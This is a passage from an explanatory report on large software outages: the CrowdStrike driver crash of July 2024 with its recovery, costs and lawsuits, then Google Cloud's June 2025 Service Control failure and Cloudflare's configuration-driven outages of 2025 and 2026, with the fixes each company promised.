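Microsoft's certification offered little protection because it covered the sensor's code, and the certificate remained valid even as the driver's instructions changed several times a day. The tests for each version used the channel files that were current at the time. The first IPC instance for customers came after the general release of version 7.11, and the one that caused the crash came more than four months after that.

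The crash needed both the faulty driver code and the new rule. The certified driver code lacked an array check, and a driver with the check would not have crashed on the same file. SecurityWeek understated the driver's role when it wrote that the cause was "not the driver per se", but the content that reached it from outside.

CrowdStrike reported in its crash analysis that the Interpreter chose which input to read "according to an index specified by Channel File 291", so a number in a data file determined which part of memory the kernel code read. In its glossary, the company compares channel files to "instruction manuals for sensors". The processor never ran those instructions directly, but the Interpreter followed them with the driver's privileges.

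Labeling the file as data would have meant more if the Interpreter had run outside the kernel. Fonts are also data files that Windows may receive from outside, and Microsoft moved the code that reads them out of the kernel so that an error in that code is less likely to crash the whole system.

Meyers defended CrowdStrike's use of the kernel at the hearing. He said the sensor needed kernel access to see what was happening and to stop attackers from disabling the sensor, and he cited Scattered Spider, a criminal group that he said regularly gains such access to turn off security tools.

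He makes a good case for collecting events and blocking attacks in the kernel, but a weaker one for comparing text patterns there. Still, moving that work elsewhere could slow the sensor down and give attackers another process to interfere with. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as new versions of Windows support this, but that a strong security product still needs a driver for some of its work.

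## The CrowdStrike outage: recovery, cost and the rules that followed

CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file after 78 minutes, but most of the computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the corrected version.

### Repairing one machine at a time

Affected computers kept crashing at startup because the sensor's driver usually read the bad file before Windows had connected to the network. Occasionally the network connected first and the sensor downloaded the corrected file in time, so CrowdStrike first advised customers to restart. Microsoft said some of its Azure cloud customers had needed as many as 15 restarts.

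If restarting failed, a technician had to delete the file. CrowdStrike's instructions were to start the computer in safe mode or the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system for repairs, then open CrowdStrike's folder, delete the file whose name began with C-00000291, and restart. This took a few minutes, but someone usually had to be at the keyboard.

Disk encryption slowed the recovery. Many organisations use Microsoft's BitLocker to stop thieves from reading stolen disks. On these computers, technicians had to type in a 48-digit key, different for each machine, before they could reach the faulty file through the recovery environment. Organisations usually keep these keys in a central directory, and some had to repair the Windows servers that held it first because those had crashed too. Microsoft soon released a USB tool that deleted the file automatically, though someone still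 had to take it to each machine.

Most office PCs could not be repaired remotely. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, slightly overstate this when they write that nobody could install the repair remotely, since some computers recovered by restarting and administrators could often reach virtual servers through the software that hosted them. Delta Air Lines said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. One estimate for McAfee's repair in 2010 was half an hour per machine, and at that rate Delta's resets would take 20,000 hours of work.

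George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 25 July. The share was about 99% on 29 July, a nearly complete recovery, since the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

The percentage of sensors online overstates the recovery because it includes computers that never crashed. If half the fleet had crashed, 97% of all sensors online would mean that only 94% of the crashed machines had returned. A connected sensor also shows only that the computer is running. An airline whose computers are running again may still have passengers and crews in the wrong cities.

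### What the damage figures count

On 20 July, Microsoft estimated that the outage had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. This is the figure usually cited, but Microsoft did not explain how it was calculated. It is not a simple count of crash reports, because Microsoft later wrote in a technical analysis that only a subset of the 8.5 million devices had sent them. The figure also counts every device equally, whether it is a rarely used laptop or a server that checks in passengers.

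The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures against cloud outages. Within a week of the crash, it estimated that the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Parametrix modelled these losses rather than adding up figures the companies had reported. The total leaves out smaller businesses, public services, and companies based outside the United States, so the worldwide cost was probably higher. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses.

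Delta claims losses of more than $500 million, about 9% of Parametrix's total, but that figure comes from a company suing for damages. Others may also end up covering some of a company's losses. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' cyber insurer has refused to pay for the airline's outage losses, telling a federal court that third parties had already compensated United in full.

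Airlines cancelled more than 5,100 flights and delayed up to 46,000 on the first day, according to a passenger complaint against CrowdStrike cited in Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. The passengers said the crash had disabled systems for calculating aircraft weight, checking in customers and answering calls, according to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025). Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights* reported.

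### Measuring hospitals from outside

The most careful measurement of the disruption covers American hospitals. Tully's team at the University of California, San Diego, was already scanning hospital networks to detect ransomware attacks. Every few hours, its software checked which internet addresses at each hospital responded. For hospitals that use Epic, a common electronic health record system, it also tested the connections used to exchange data with other software. In the address scans, the team recorded an outage when the number of responses differed from the previous two weeks' norm by at least two standard deviations.

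Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759, or 34%, had a detectable disruption right after the update. In the address scans, 58% recovered within six hours and about 8% took more than 48 hours. The researchers then tried to identify 1,098 services that had stopped responding, and classed 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing medical images. More than half of the 1,098 were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

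The evidence that so many hospitals had trouble at once is good. Connections to patient records failed about six times a day in the two weeks before the update and 128 times on 19 July. However, the scans could not show whether a hospital used CrowdStrike's product, so the link to CrowdStrike depends mainly on timing. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see most systems behind firewalls, and that staff may have had a way to keep working when an outside connection failed. Nearly all their data came from hospitals that use Epic. They did not measure harm to patients, and 759 is not an estimate of how many hospitals had to cancel treatment.

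### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, alleging that the company had released the update with almost no testing and "without staged deployments". On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of the case to proceed. She decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, not whether CrowdStrike was at fault.

The judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, as Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). ITPro quotes her as noting Delta's argument that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. This is plausible, because CrowdStrike has since begun testing every new rule in the real Interpreter, according to its root cause analysis. But Georgia law defines gross negligence as a failure to take even slight care. CrowdStrike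 can answer that its Validator had checked the file and that the template had passed a stress test in March, though Delta can reply that neither was a test of the new rule.

The judge also allowed a claim of computer trespass. Delta says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates and that CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers anyway. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike maintains that its subscription agreement authorised the access. In July 2024 customers could hold back new versions of the sensor but not new content, so the court may have to decide whether a customer that refused new versions had still agreed to new content. Ellerbe dismissed a fraud claim about statements CrowdStrike allegedly made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022.

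That contract limits what either side can recover and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told CRN that any surviving claim will be subject to a cap in the "single-digit-millions of dollars", which is less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Delta's gross negligence claim matters so much because courts are generally reluctant to apply such caps to gross negligence. Still, Delta's general arguments for going beyond the contract did not persuade Ellerbe, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, told Security Management that most security suppliers have similar contracts, and that a customer who wins may spend more on lawyers than it receives.

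CrowdStrike filed its own suit on the day Delta did, blaming Delta's negligence for the number of cancellations. It pointed out that other airlines had recovered sooner, and attributed the difference to Delta's "antiquated IT infrastructure". Microsoft also blamed outdated systems, and both companies said Delta had refused offers of help. These arguments concern how long the disruption lasted, not why Delta's computers crashed, and could reduce the damages if a court accepts them.

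The case was still in discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence, according to the latest filing, CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the period to 30 April 2026. As of early October 2026, neither company appears to have announced a settlement or a later ruling on liability.

### Passengers and shareholders

Most of the other lawsuits against CrowdStrike have failed, for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of its testing. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed the passengers' claims because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services. CrowdStrike (2025) quotes the court's view that suing a supplier instead of an airline makes no difference. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026) with a single word, "Affirmed". Curley's *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage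 Suit* (2026) reports that a passenger has since asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

Shareholders sued CrowdStrike, accusing it of hiding inadequate testing. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) says the share price fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, wiping out $25 billion of market value. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit in January 2026. He found two questionable statements about federal security requirements but no strong sign of intent to defraud. The shareholders did not appeal.

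Passengers are also suing Delta, saying it refused them refunds. In January 2026 a federal judge let them revive some claims the court had dismissed earlier, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists outage expenses of $60 million for the year to January 2025 and $118 million for the next, after expected insurance payments. The following quarter added $18 million. The total, about $196 million, is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate for the Fortune 500, though it seems to exclude the concessions CrowdStrike made to retain customers. Unless Delta recovers more than the cap allows, CrowdStrike's customers will have borne most of the cost of its mistake. The prospect of damages therefore gives suppliers only a weak reason to release updates more carefully, although the fall in CrowdStrike's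 share price may have given them a stronger one.

### Requirements for security suppliers

CrowdStrike and Microsoft have made four main changes since the outage:

| Change | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's rings and customer controls | Limit how many machines receive a bad file | In force |
| Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI) 3.0 | Require gradual updates from Microsoft's security partners | In force by June 2025 |
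| Quick Machine Recovery | Repair Windows computers that cannot start | In general release since August 2025 |
| Windows endpoint security platform | Let security products run outside the kernel | Private preview planned for July 2025; general release unconfirmed |

CrowdStrike now sends content through deployment rings and lets customers delay or pin it. MVI 3.0, the current version of Microsoft's programme for antivirus and other security suppliers, extends the use of rings to other companies. Members must release updates gradually through these rings, monitor the results and test their incident response plans, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). In the same announcement, a CrowdStrike executive said the company had met all the new standards.

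A member that followed these rules could not have sent the July 2024 file to everyone at once. But the rules are a condition of partnership, not a law. Microsoft's announcement also does not specify how small the first ring must be or how long an update must stay there, so a member could use rings and still move through them too quickly to notice a crash.

Quick Machine Recovery is meant to repair computers that a bad update has disabled. After repeated failed starts, the computer enters the Windows Recovery Environment, connects to the network and checks for a fix from Microsoft. In July 2024, such a fix could have deleted the faulty file without a visit from a technician. The feature is also another way to change many machines at once, although it reaches only those that are failing to start.

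Its coverage is most limited on business computers and servers, where CrowdStrike's customers most need it. Microsoft announced it for Windows 11 version 24H2 and turned it on by default in the Home edition, but left administrators to decide whether to enable it on the Pro and Enterprise editions that businesses use. The announcement does not mention Windows Server, so a company with thousands of crashed servers might still have to repair them another way.

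Products on the endpoint security platform would run in user mode, as ordinary applications do, so a bad memory read would normally close only the product. The computer might lose its protection until the product restarted, but the supplier could still send it a correction. In June 2025, CrowdStrike said it was committed to developing a product for the platform, and ESET, another security company, was giving Microsoft detailed feedback to avoid any loss of security or speed.

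Even a finished platform would not prevent every failure of this kind, since a security product outside the kernel could still delete a file that Windows needs, as McAfee's scanner did in 2010.

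## Google Cloud, June 2025: a policy record with blank fields

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud, which rents computing power, storage and software to other companies, began rejecting requests worldwide. As in the CrowdStrike outage, new data had triggered a dormant fault in code that the company had released gradually. But the program that crashed ran on Google's own servers, so customers had nothing to repair and could do little except wait.

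The outage lasted three hours by Google's official count. In a preliminary report, Google (2025) listed more than 70 affected Google Cloud products, along with Gmail, Google Drive and eight other office services. Machines that customers were already renting kept running. The failures were in API requests, the messages a program sends to have another program do something, such as fetch a stored file or start a new machine.

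### What Service Control does

Before Google Cloud acts on an API request, it checks whether the sender has permission and is within its usage limit, or quota. The core program in these checks is Service Control, according to Google's full incident report, which Ventrata, a customer, reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

A typical quota limits how many requests one customer's project can make per minute. According to *Rate Limiting*, Google Cloud's guide for services that use Service Control, each service has a default limit, the service's owner can replace it for a particular customer, and the customer can set a lower limit for itself. If the default is 1,000, the owner's setting is 5,000 and the customer's is 2,000, the limit is 2,000. If neither the owner nor the customer has set a limit, the default applies. Software that reads quota settings therefore has to expect some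 values to be missing, although Google has not published the format of the internal record that caused the outage.

Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a database in the same region, so a crash in Belgium need not affect Iowa. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google's database system, Spanner, copies every policy change to all regions almost instantly.

### Staged code, unstaged data

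On 29 May, Google added more quota checks to Service Control and released the new version region by region. Nothing went wrong during the rollout because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time (17:45 UTC) on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google's preliminary report called it an "invalid automated quota update". The full report does not mention automation and says Google afterwards froze "manual policy pushes", so it is unclear whether a person or a program made the change. Spanner copied the change worldwide within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the new policy, ran the faulty code and crashed.

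As Congdon (2025) points out in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, Google rolled out the code in stages but not the data that activated it. A slower code rollout could have helped only if some regions had happened to still be running the old version on 12 June.

Google did not explain what the new checks were for or how unusual the policy change was. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, asks whether this was the first policy change since 29 May. If the new code had already handled many others, the blank fields were probably the main problem, and rejecting incomplete records on entry would have prevented the outage. If this was the first policy to use the new feature, Google had released the feature everywhere without testing it on the kind of data it was meant for. Google's statement that the code needed a policy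 change to trigger it is weak evidence for the second possibility.

A delayed quota fault had caused an earlier Google outage. In October 2020, Google began moving the service that manages user IDs to a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place, and these wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. The outage came in December and lasted about an hour, according to SiliconANGLE (2020).

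### The null pointer

Programs often find data through a *pointer*, which holds its memory address. A *null pointer* holds zero, which marks an empty entry. CrowdStrike's driver did check for empty entries. Code that might receive a null pointer should make the same check, then use a default value or reject the record.

Service Control's new code lacked adequate error handling for blank fields. When it reached them, it tried to use a null pointer as if it pointed to real data, and crashed.

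Service Control went into a crash loop because it read the same policy from the database at each restart. Many API requests returned error 503 (service unavailable).

Customers saw other errors too. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, reported in *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that requests to Fitbit failed from some places and succeeded from others, while Spotify repeatedly returned error 401 ("unauthorised"). ThousandEyes inferred that the bad data had spread unevenly and that some copies of Service Control had read blank fields as "permission denied". Google's account supports neither idea. ThousandEyes also offered a simpler explanation, that each company's software reacted differently when it could not get permission from Google.

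### The red button

Google's engineers found the cause quickly. Recovery took much longer:

| Time from the start (10:49 a.m. Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are already investigating |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause and are preparing the "red button" |
| 25 minutes | The red button is ready |
| 40 minutes | It has reached every region, and smaller regions begin to recover |
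| 57 minutes | Google posts its first public notice |
| About 2 hours | All regions except us-central1 have recovered |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovers in us-central1 |
| 3 hours | The outage officially ends |
| 7 hours 29 minutes | The last affected product, an AI service, recovers |

The red button was a kill switch that Google had included with the new code on 29 May. It let Service Control bypass the faulty quota check without a new software release. But the bad policy had spread in seconds, and the switch took 40 minutes to reach every region. Google does not explain why a control built in advance still needed so much preparation. It also does not say whether engineers considered correcting the policy itself. A corrected policy could have spread as quickly as the original, though another instant worldwide change would also have been risky.

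Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends having a kill switch, which it calls a "Big Red Button", and releasing every change in stages, starting with a canary. It illustrates the need for a canary with a change to YouTube's caching settings that disabled the site for 13 minutes. In June 2025, the Google Cloud code had a kill switch, but the policy change wasn't tried on a canary first.

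### Why us-central1 took longer

The red button stopped the crashes, but in some large regions, including us-central1 in Iowa, it led many copies of Service Control to restart at once. They all tried to read the same Spanner table and overloaded it.

Service Control did not have *randomised exponential backoff*, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay so that copies do not all retry at once. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting* recommends this method to outside developers who use the Service Control API. Because Service Control lacked it, Google's engineers had to limit how fast the copies restarted and send some traffic to databases serving several regions.

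ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* (2025) describes the recovery in us-central1 as taking another two hours and 40 minutes after the red button. The region would then have recovered at about 2:09 p.m., 20 minutes after the official end of the outage, so Google was more likely counting from when the outage began.

### When the tools for an outage fail too

Google's status page depended on systems that the outage had disabled, which delayed the first public notice. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of the status updates, dates that notice to 18:46 UTC. Engineers at GitLab, which hosts software projects, had received their first alerts at 18:06, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*. Other customers lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

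Cloudflare had a similar problem. Its Workers KV service, which stores settings and login data for many of its other products, relied partly on an outside cloud provider. Cloudflare did not name the provider, but ITPro identifies it as Google. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) reports that about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed during an outage of almost two and a half hours. An emergency control for disconnecting users from Cloudflare's WARP network app also stopped working because it depended on Workers KV.

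Cloudflare's Access product, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, *fails closed*, meaning it refuses entry if it cannot verify someone. Every login that required an identity check therefore failed during the outage. For Turnstile, which distinguishes people from bots, Cloudflare used kill switches to avoid locking visitors out. While these were on, an attacker could have reused a valid pass.

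### Would Google's missing safeguards have worked?

Google named three missing safeguards: error handling, a feature flag and randomised backoff. Backoff would have shortened recovery in the largest regions but would not have prevented the crash.

Better error handling would have kept Service Control running, but it would still have needed a rule for requests it could not check. Google already had such a rule for quotas. *Rate Limiting* advises services to *fail open*, or accept requests, if the quota system is unavailable, because most customers are well below their limits. Google Cloud's *Method* warns developers that the system may return errors deliberately, to prevent their software from depending on it completely. On 12 June, Google's own services depended completely on Service Control.

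Failing open would be dangerous for authorisation, since it could give strangers access to private data. Service Control checked both authorisation and quotas, so a fault in the quota code also stopped requests that needed only authorisation. Google promised to divide the program into modules, which should let authorisation continue while a broken quota check fails open. However, Google wrote that Service Control would still serve requests if "a corresponding check fails", without making an exception for authorisation.

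Google was most confident about the feature flag. It wrote that if it had used one to turn the feature on for internal projects first and then region by region, "the issue would have been caught in staging". That is probably too strong, because the result would have been the same if Google had turned the flag on everywhere by 12 June without testing a policy that contained blank fields. Engineers would have caught the fault if they had tested the feature with such a policy on internal projects. The flag would also have limited the damage if most regions still had the feature off when the bad policy arrived.

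### What Google promised, and what it has shown

As soon as the service recovered, Google froze manual policy updates and changes to Service Control until it could fix the system. It promised to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default, improve its testing and error handling, check that its systems use randomised backoff, and keep its monitoring and customer notices working during an outage.

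Google promised to review every system that uses globally copied data and make such data spread in steps, with time to detect problems, even where the business wants near-instant consistency. Of its promises, this one addresses the cause most directly. A customer's quota could differ between regions while a change is spreading, but that seems minor beside a worldwide outage. If Google had sent the 12 June policy to one small region first and watched it for even a few minutes, the crashes there would have given engineers a reason to stop.

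Google gave no deadlines for these changes and does not appear to have publicly confirmed completing them. After a power failure shut down part of its London region in October 2026, it did give actual or expected completion dates for most of the data centre repairs (Google Cloud, 2026). It also said it was developing a way to turn internal alerts about regional problems into customer notices automatically. This suggests that Google had not finished improving its communications 16 months after it promised to do so. The power failure had nothing to do with policy data, so the report gives little indication of whether Google completed the other changes.

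British financial regulators have asked Google for information about the London outage, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* (2026). They can do this because Britain has designated Google a critical supplier to the financial sector. Google's customers elsewhere have mostly had to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

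## Cloudflare, November and December 2025: configuration sent to the whole network

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's servers began returning error pages for many of the websites behind them. X, Spotify and OpenAI's services went down or became hard to reach, according to International Business Times Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026). Cloudflare called the outage its worst since the firewall failure of July 2019. A shorter outage followed on 5 December. In both, the change that triggered the failure went to the whole network within seconds, as with Google's policy record that June.

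### The feature file

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to give each request to a website a bot score, which estimates whether the request comes from a person or an automated program. Customers can write rules that block requests based on their scores. The model calculates the score from *features*, which are traits of the request. One feature might be the number of requests the same address sent in the past minute.

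The feature file lists the features the model should use. Because bot operators change tactics quickly, a database query generated a new file every five minutes and each one went to every server, according to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025). The model used about 60 features. To save time, the servers reserved memory for 200 features in advance, and the software treated 200 as a limit.

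### A query that returned too many rows

The information for the file came from ClickHouse, a database system that spreads its data over many machines. Users normally query tables in a database called "default", which gathers results from all the machines. The data is stored in underlying tables in another database, "r0". Users already had indirect access to r0, but when they requested a list of columns, they saw only those in default.

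Cloudflare wanted queries to run under each user's own account instead of a shared one, partly to keep one user's bad query from affecting others. At 11:05 UTC it began giving users explicit access to r0, and r0's columns started to appear in the lists too.

The query behind the feature file asked for the name and type of every column in a table called http_requests_features, but did not say which database to look in. In simplified form, the result changed like this:

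```
Before:   feature_1   number      (from default)
          feature_2   number      (from default)

After:    feature_1   number      (from default)
          feature_1   number      (from r0)
          feature_2   number      (from default)
          feature_2   number      (from r0)
```

The result did not include the notes on the right, so the program that built the file received pairs of identical rows and treated each row as a separate feature.

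Cloudflare says the file doubled in size and passed the limit of 200, but twice 60 is only 120. Elsewhere the company says the number of rows "more than" doubled. Passing 200 would have required it to more than triple, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference.

### Error pages and scores of zero

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that relays traffic between visitors and websites. The new proxy is written in Rust, a programming language in which a function that might fail can return either a result or an error. The proxy set a sensible limit on the number of features and produced an error when there were too many. But Cloudflare had not decided what a server should do with a file that exceeded the limit, and the code that received the error used a command called *unwrap*, which stops the program when it finds an error. Requests that depended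 on Bot Management then failed.

The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore turned away real visitors, while those who did not use it were unaffected. This failure was milder overall but harder to detect, because the old proxy reported no errors.

### Why it looked like an attack

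Cloudflare applied the permission change to one part of the database cluster at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the change. Each file went to the whole network, so Cloudflare's servers repeatedly failed and recovered until every part of the cluster had the change and every file was bad.

Cloudflare was therefore running a staged rollout that morning, but the stages were parts of a database, so they did not limit how many web servers received a bad file. The staging mainly made the fault harder to diagnose.

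Staff suspected an attack because internal faults don't usually come and go like this. A network of hijacked devices called Aisuru had recently launched several very large attacks. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' systems, went down at the same time, which Cloudflare says was a coincidence. In 2019, staff had also wondered at first about a new kind of attack. João (2026), in *The Internet Brief #2*, writes that most big outages that look like attacks are self-inflicted.

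| Time (UTC) | Event on 18 November |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare begins changing the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Customers' traffic starts to fail (Cloudflare's report gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two internal services, Workers KV and Access, around the new proxy, which reduces errors |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an old one |
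| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and successfully test an old one |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place worldwide and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Engineers took about two hours to identify the file and almost another hour to replace it, although a new file normally spread in seconds. Cloudflare wrote that December that its own security controls had contributed to the delay by keeping staff from tools they needed. Customers had trouble logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page depended on Turnstile, which was also down. Once the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for most of an hour.

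### Treating internal files as untrusted input

The first repair on Cloudflare's list was to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input. Programmers learn to distrust user input because it may be malformed or malicious, but a file from the company's own database can also be faulty. A change to database permissions corrupted this one, and no person looked at it before it went out.

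Simple checks could have stopped the program that builds the file from publishing one with repeated names, or one far longer than the last, since the file's size had previously been constant. Each server could also have checked the file on arrival and kept the old one if the new one failed.

Such checks work only if someone specifies the right limits, and CrowdStrike had not. A checker at Cloudflare that allowed 500 features would have approved the November file, but loading the file into a real copy of the proxy before publishing it would have visibly crashed that copy.

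### 5 December: switching off a test tool

The December outage began with Cloudflare's response to a critical vulnerability that researchers had disclosed in React Server Components, part of a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the body of each request in memory while it checks for attacks. To protect more customers, the company was raising the limit on that memory from 128 KB to 1 MB, and it released this change gradually.

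During the staged rollout of this urgent change, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They did this through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which could not release changes gradually and sent them to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*).

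The engineers followed the standard procedure for using a kill switch to turn off the firewall rule that the test tool relied on. Most rules block or log a request, but this one had the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Nobody had used the kill switch on that kind of rule before. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the results of the rules it had not run. The missing results caused an error, and the proxy returned error 500 to visitors.

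The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. These customers were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers reversed the change at 09:11.

The fault had been in the old proxy for many years. Cloudflare points out that languages such as Rust prevent this type of error, and the new proxy, written in Rust, was unaffected in December. In November, though, the new proxy had crashed while the old one kept running. Rust required the programmer to acknowledge that loading the file could fail, but could not ensure a sensible response.

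Cloudflare had begun reviewing the global configuration system after the November outage but had not finished. It said the planned changes would have helped prevent the December outage. It stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and undo them.

### The case for instant changes

After Cloudflare's 2019 outage, Graham-Cumming promised to release new firewall rules in stages and keep immediate global release for active attacks. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) also identified the global-only release of rules as a reason the damage was so widespread. The promise covered only firewall rules, and more than six years later Cloudflare acknowledged that it had not applied the same controls to configuration changes as to software.

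Releasing firewall rules quickly does protect customers, because a rule can shield websites whose owners have not yet installed a patch. In May 2019, Cloudflare quickly released a rule against a vulnerability in Microsoft's SharePoint, and attempts to exploit it rose sharply soon after the public announcement. Criminals can copy the working attacks that researchers often publish to help others test their defences. Defenders may also have less time to respond than before. João reports that in November 2026 Google's threat intelligence team described an AI framework that turns security patches into working attacks with no human involved.

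Fast distribution also helps end outages. Cloudflare's reversal on 5 December reached the whole network in about a minute, whereas in June Google's red button took 40 minutes to reach every region.

Neither of the two 2025 changes had to reach every server at once. If Cloudflare had tried each feature file in one data centre for five minutes, the other servers would have used a slightly older file in the meantime. Bot detection might have been a little less accurate, but the new proxy would have crashed in one place instead of everywhere. The other change, which turned off an unneeded test tool, could have waited for hours.

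### Code Orange: Fail Small

On 19 December 2025, Cloudflare announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work. The company promised to release any configuration change to its network gradually, as it already did with software, to make its systems handle errors better, and to improve staff access to tools during an outage.

Configuration would go through Health Mediated Deployment, the system of health checks and automatic rollbacks that Cloudflare already used for software. In *Scaling with safety*, Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues give the example of a team that requires that fewer than 0.1% of requests return error 500 over ten minutes. If traffic were steady and every request to the first group of machines failed, the errors would reach that limit in 0.6 seconds, though collecting the measurements would take longer. Cloudflare also replays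 data from past incidents to test how quickly the system would have reacted.

This check would probably have caught the November file on the new proxy, but it would have missed the failure on the old one, which returned incorrect scores without errors. To catch that failure, Cloudflare would have to monitor the scores themselves, for instance for a sudden rise in zeros.

Teams could already release configuration gradually, but it took so much work that few did so consistently. Cloudflare therefore built Snapstone, which packages any piece of configuration a team chooses, releases it in steps, and reverses it automatically if measurements worsen. A server that cannot read a new feature file should now use the old one, or let traffic through if it has none.

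Cloudflare created backup login routes to 18 important internal services for emergencies and held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. A similar lockout had slowed its recovery in 2019, nearly seven years earlier.

Cloudflare also wrote engineering rules that AI tools apply when they review code. One bans *unwrap* outside tests and build scripts. Cloudflare claims that if it had enforced the rules earlier, reviewers would have rejected the code behind both outages. That is plausible for November, because *unwrap* is easy to find. The December fault was many years old, so a review of new code could have stopped it only if the rules had existed when someone wrote it.

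### An outage caused by the repair work

Some customers use their own blocks of internet addresses with Cloudflare, which announces those blocks to other networks so that traffic can reach them. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare accidentally stopped announcing about 1,100 of these blocks, a quarter of the total. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the error to a change made under Fail Small that was meant to replace a risky manual process for removing blocks.

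The new program requested the blocks awaiting deletion but left the setting that selects them empty, so the server returned every block and the program began deleting them. As in November, a query had returned far more than its author intended, and the next program accepted the result. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) noted the irony that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the incident.

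The program worked through the blocks gradually, so most customers were unaffected. But no health check stopped it, and an engineer stopped it only after 50 minutes. Cloudflare had not yet finished a system for quickly restoring an earlier state, and the last customers recovered at 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the withdrawals began. The company said it would add an automatic stop for unusually fast or large withdrawals.

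### Progress by late 2026

Cloudflare had aimed to finish Fail Small by the end of March 2026 and announced its completion on 1 May. The completed work was somewhat narrower than the original plan, which covered any configuration change sent to the network. In the May announcement, Cloudflare said that internal changes go out gradually "in most cases", including all configuration for products that handle customers' traffic, but it did not list the exceptions. Customers' own settings presumably still take effect within seconds, since the announcement mentions only internal changes. Cloudflare was still working to give more of its systems separate copies for different groups of customers.

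These claims come from Cloudflare, and no outside audit appears to have tested them. The company does not seem to have reported another network-wide failure of this kind by late November 2026. Cloudflare's list of post-mortems, as copied in August, had nothing newer than the May announcement, but this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the February outage. On 26 November 2026, a fault disrupted Cloudflare's dashboard and the related APIs that customers' programs use to change settings. According to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026), it did not affect the delivery of stored website files or the security features on Cloudflare's network.

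## Microsoft, October 2025 and November 2026: faults that passed a staged rollout

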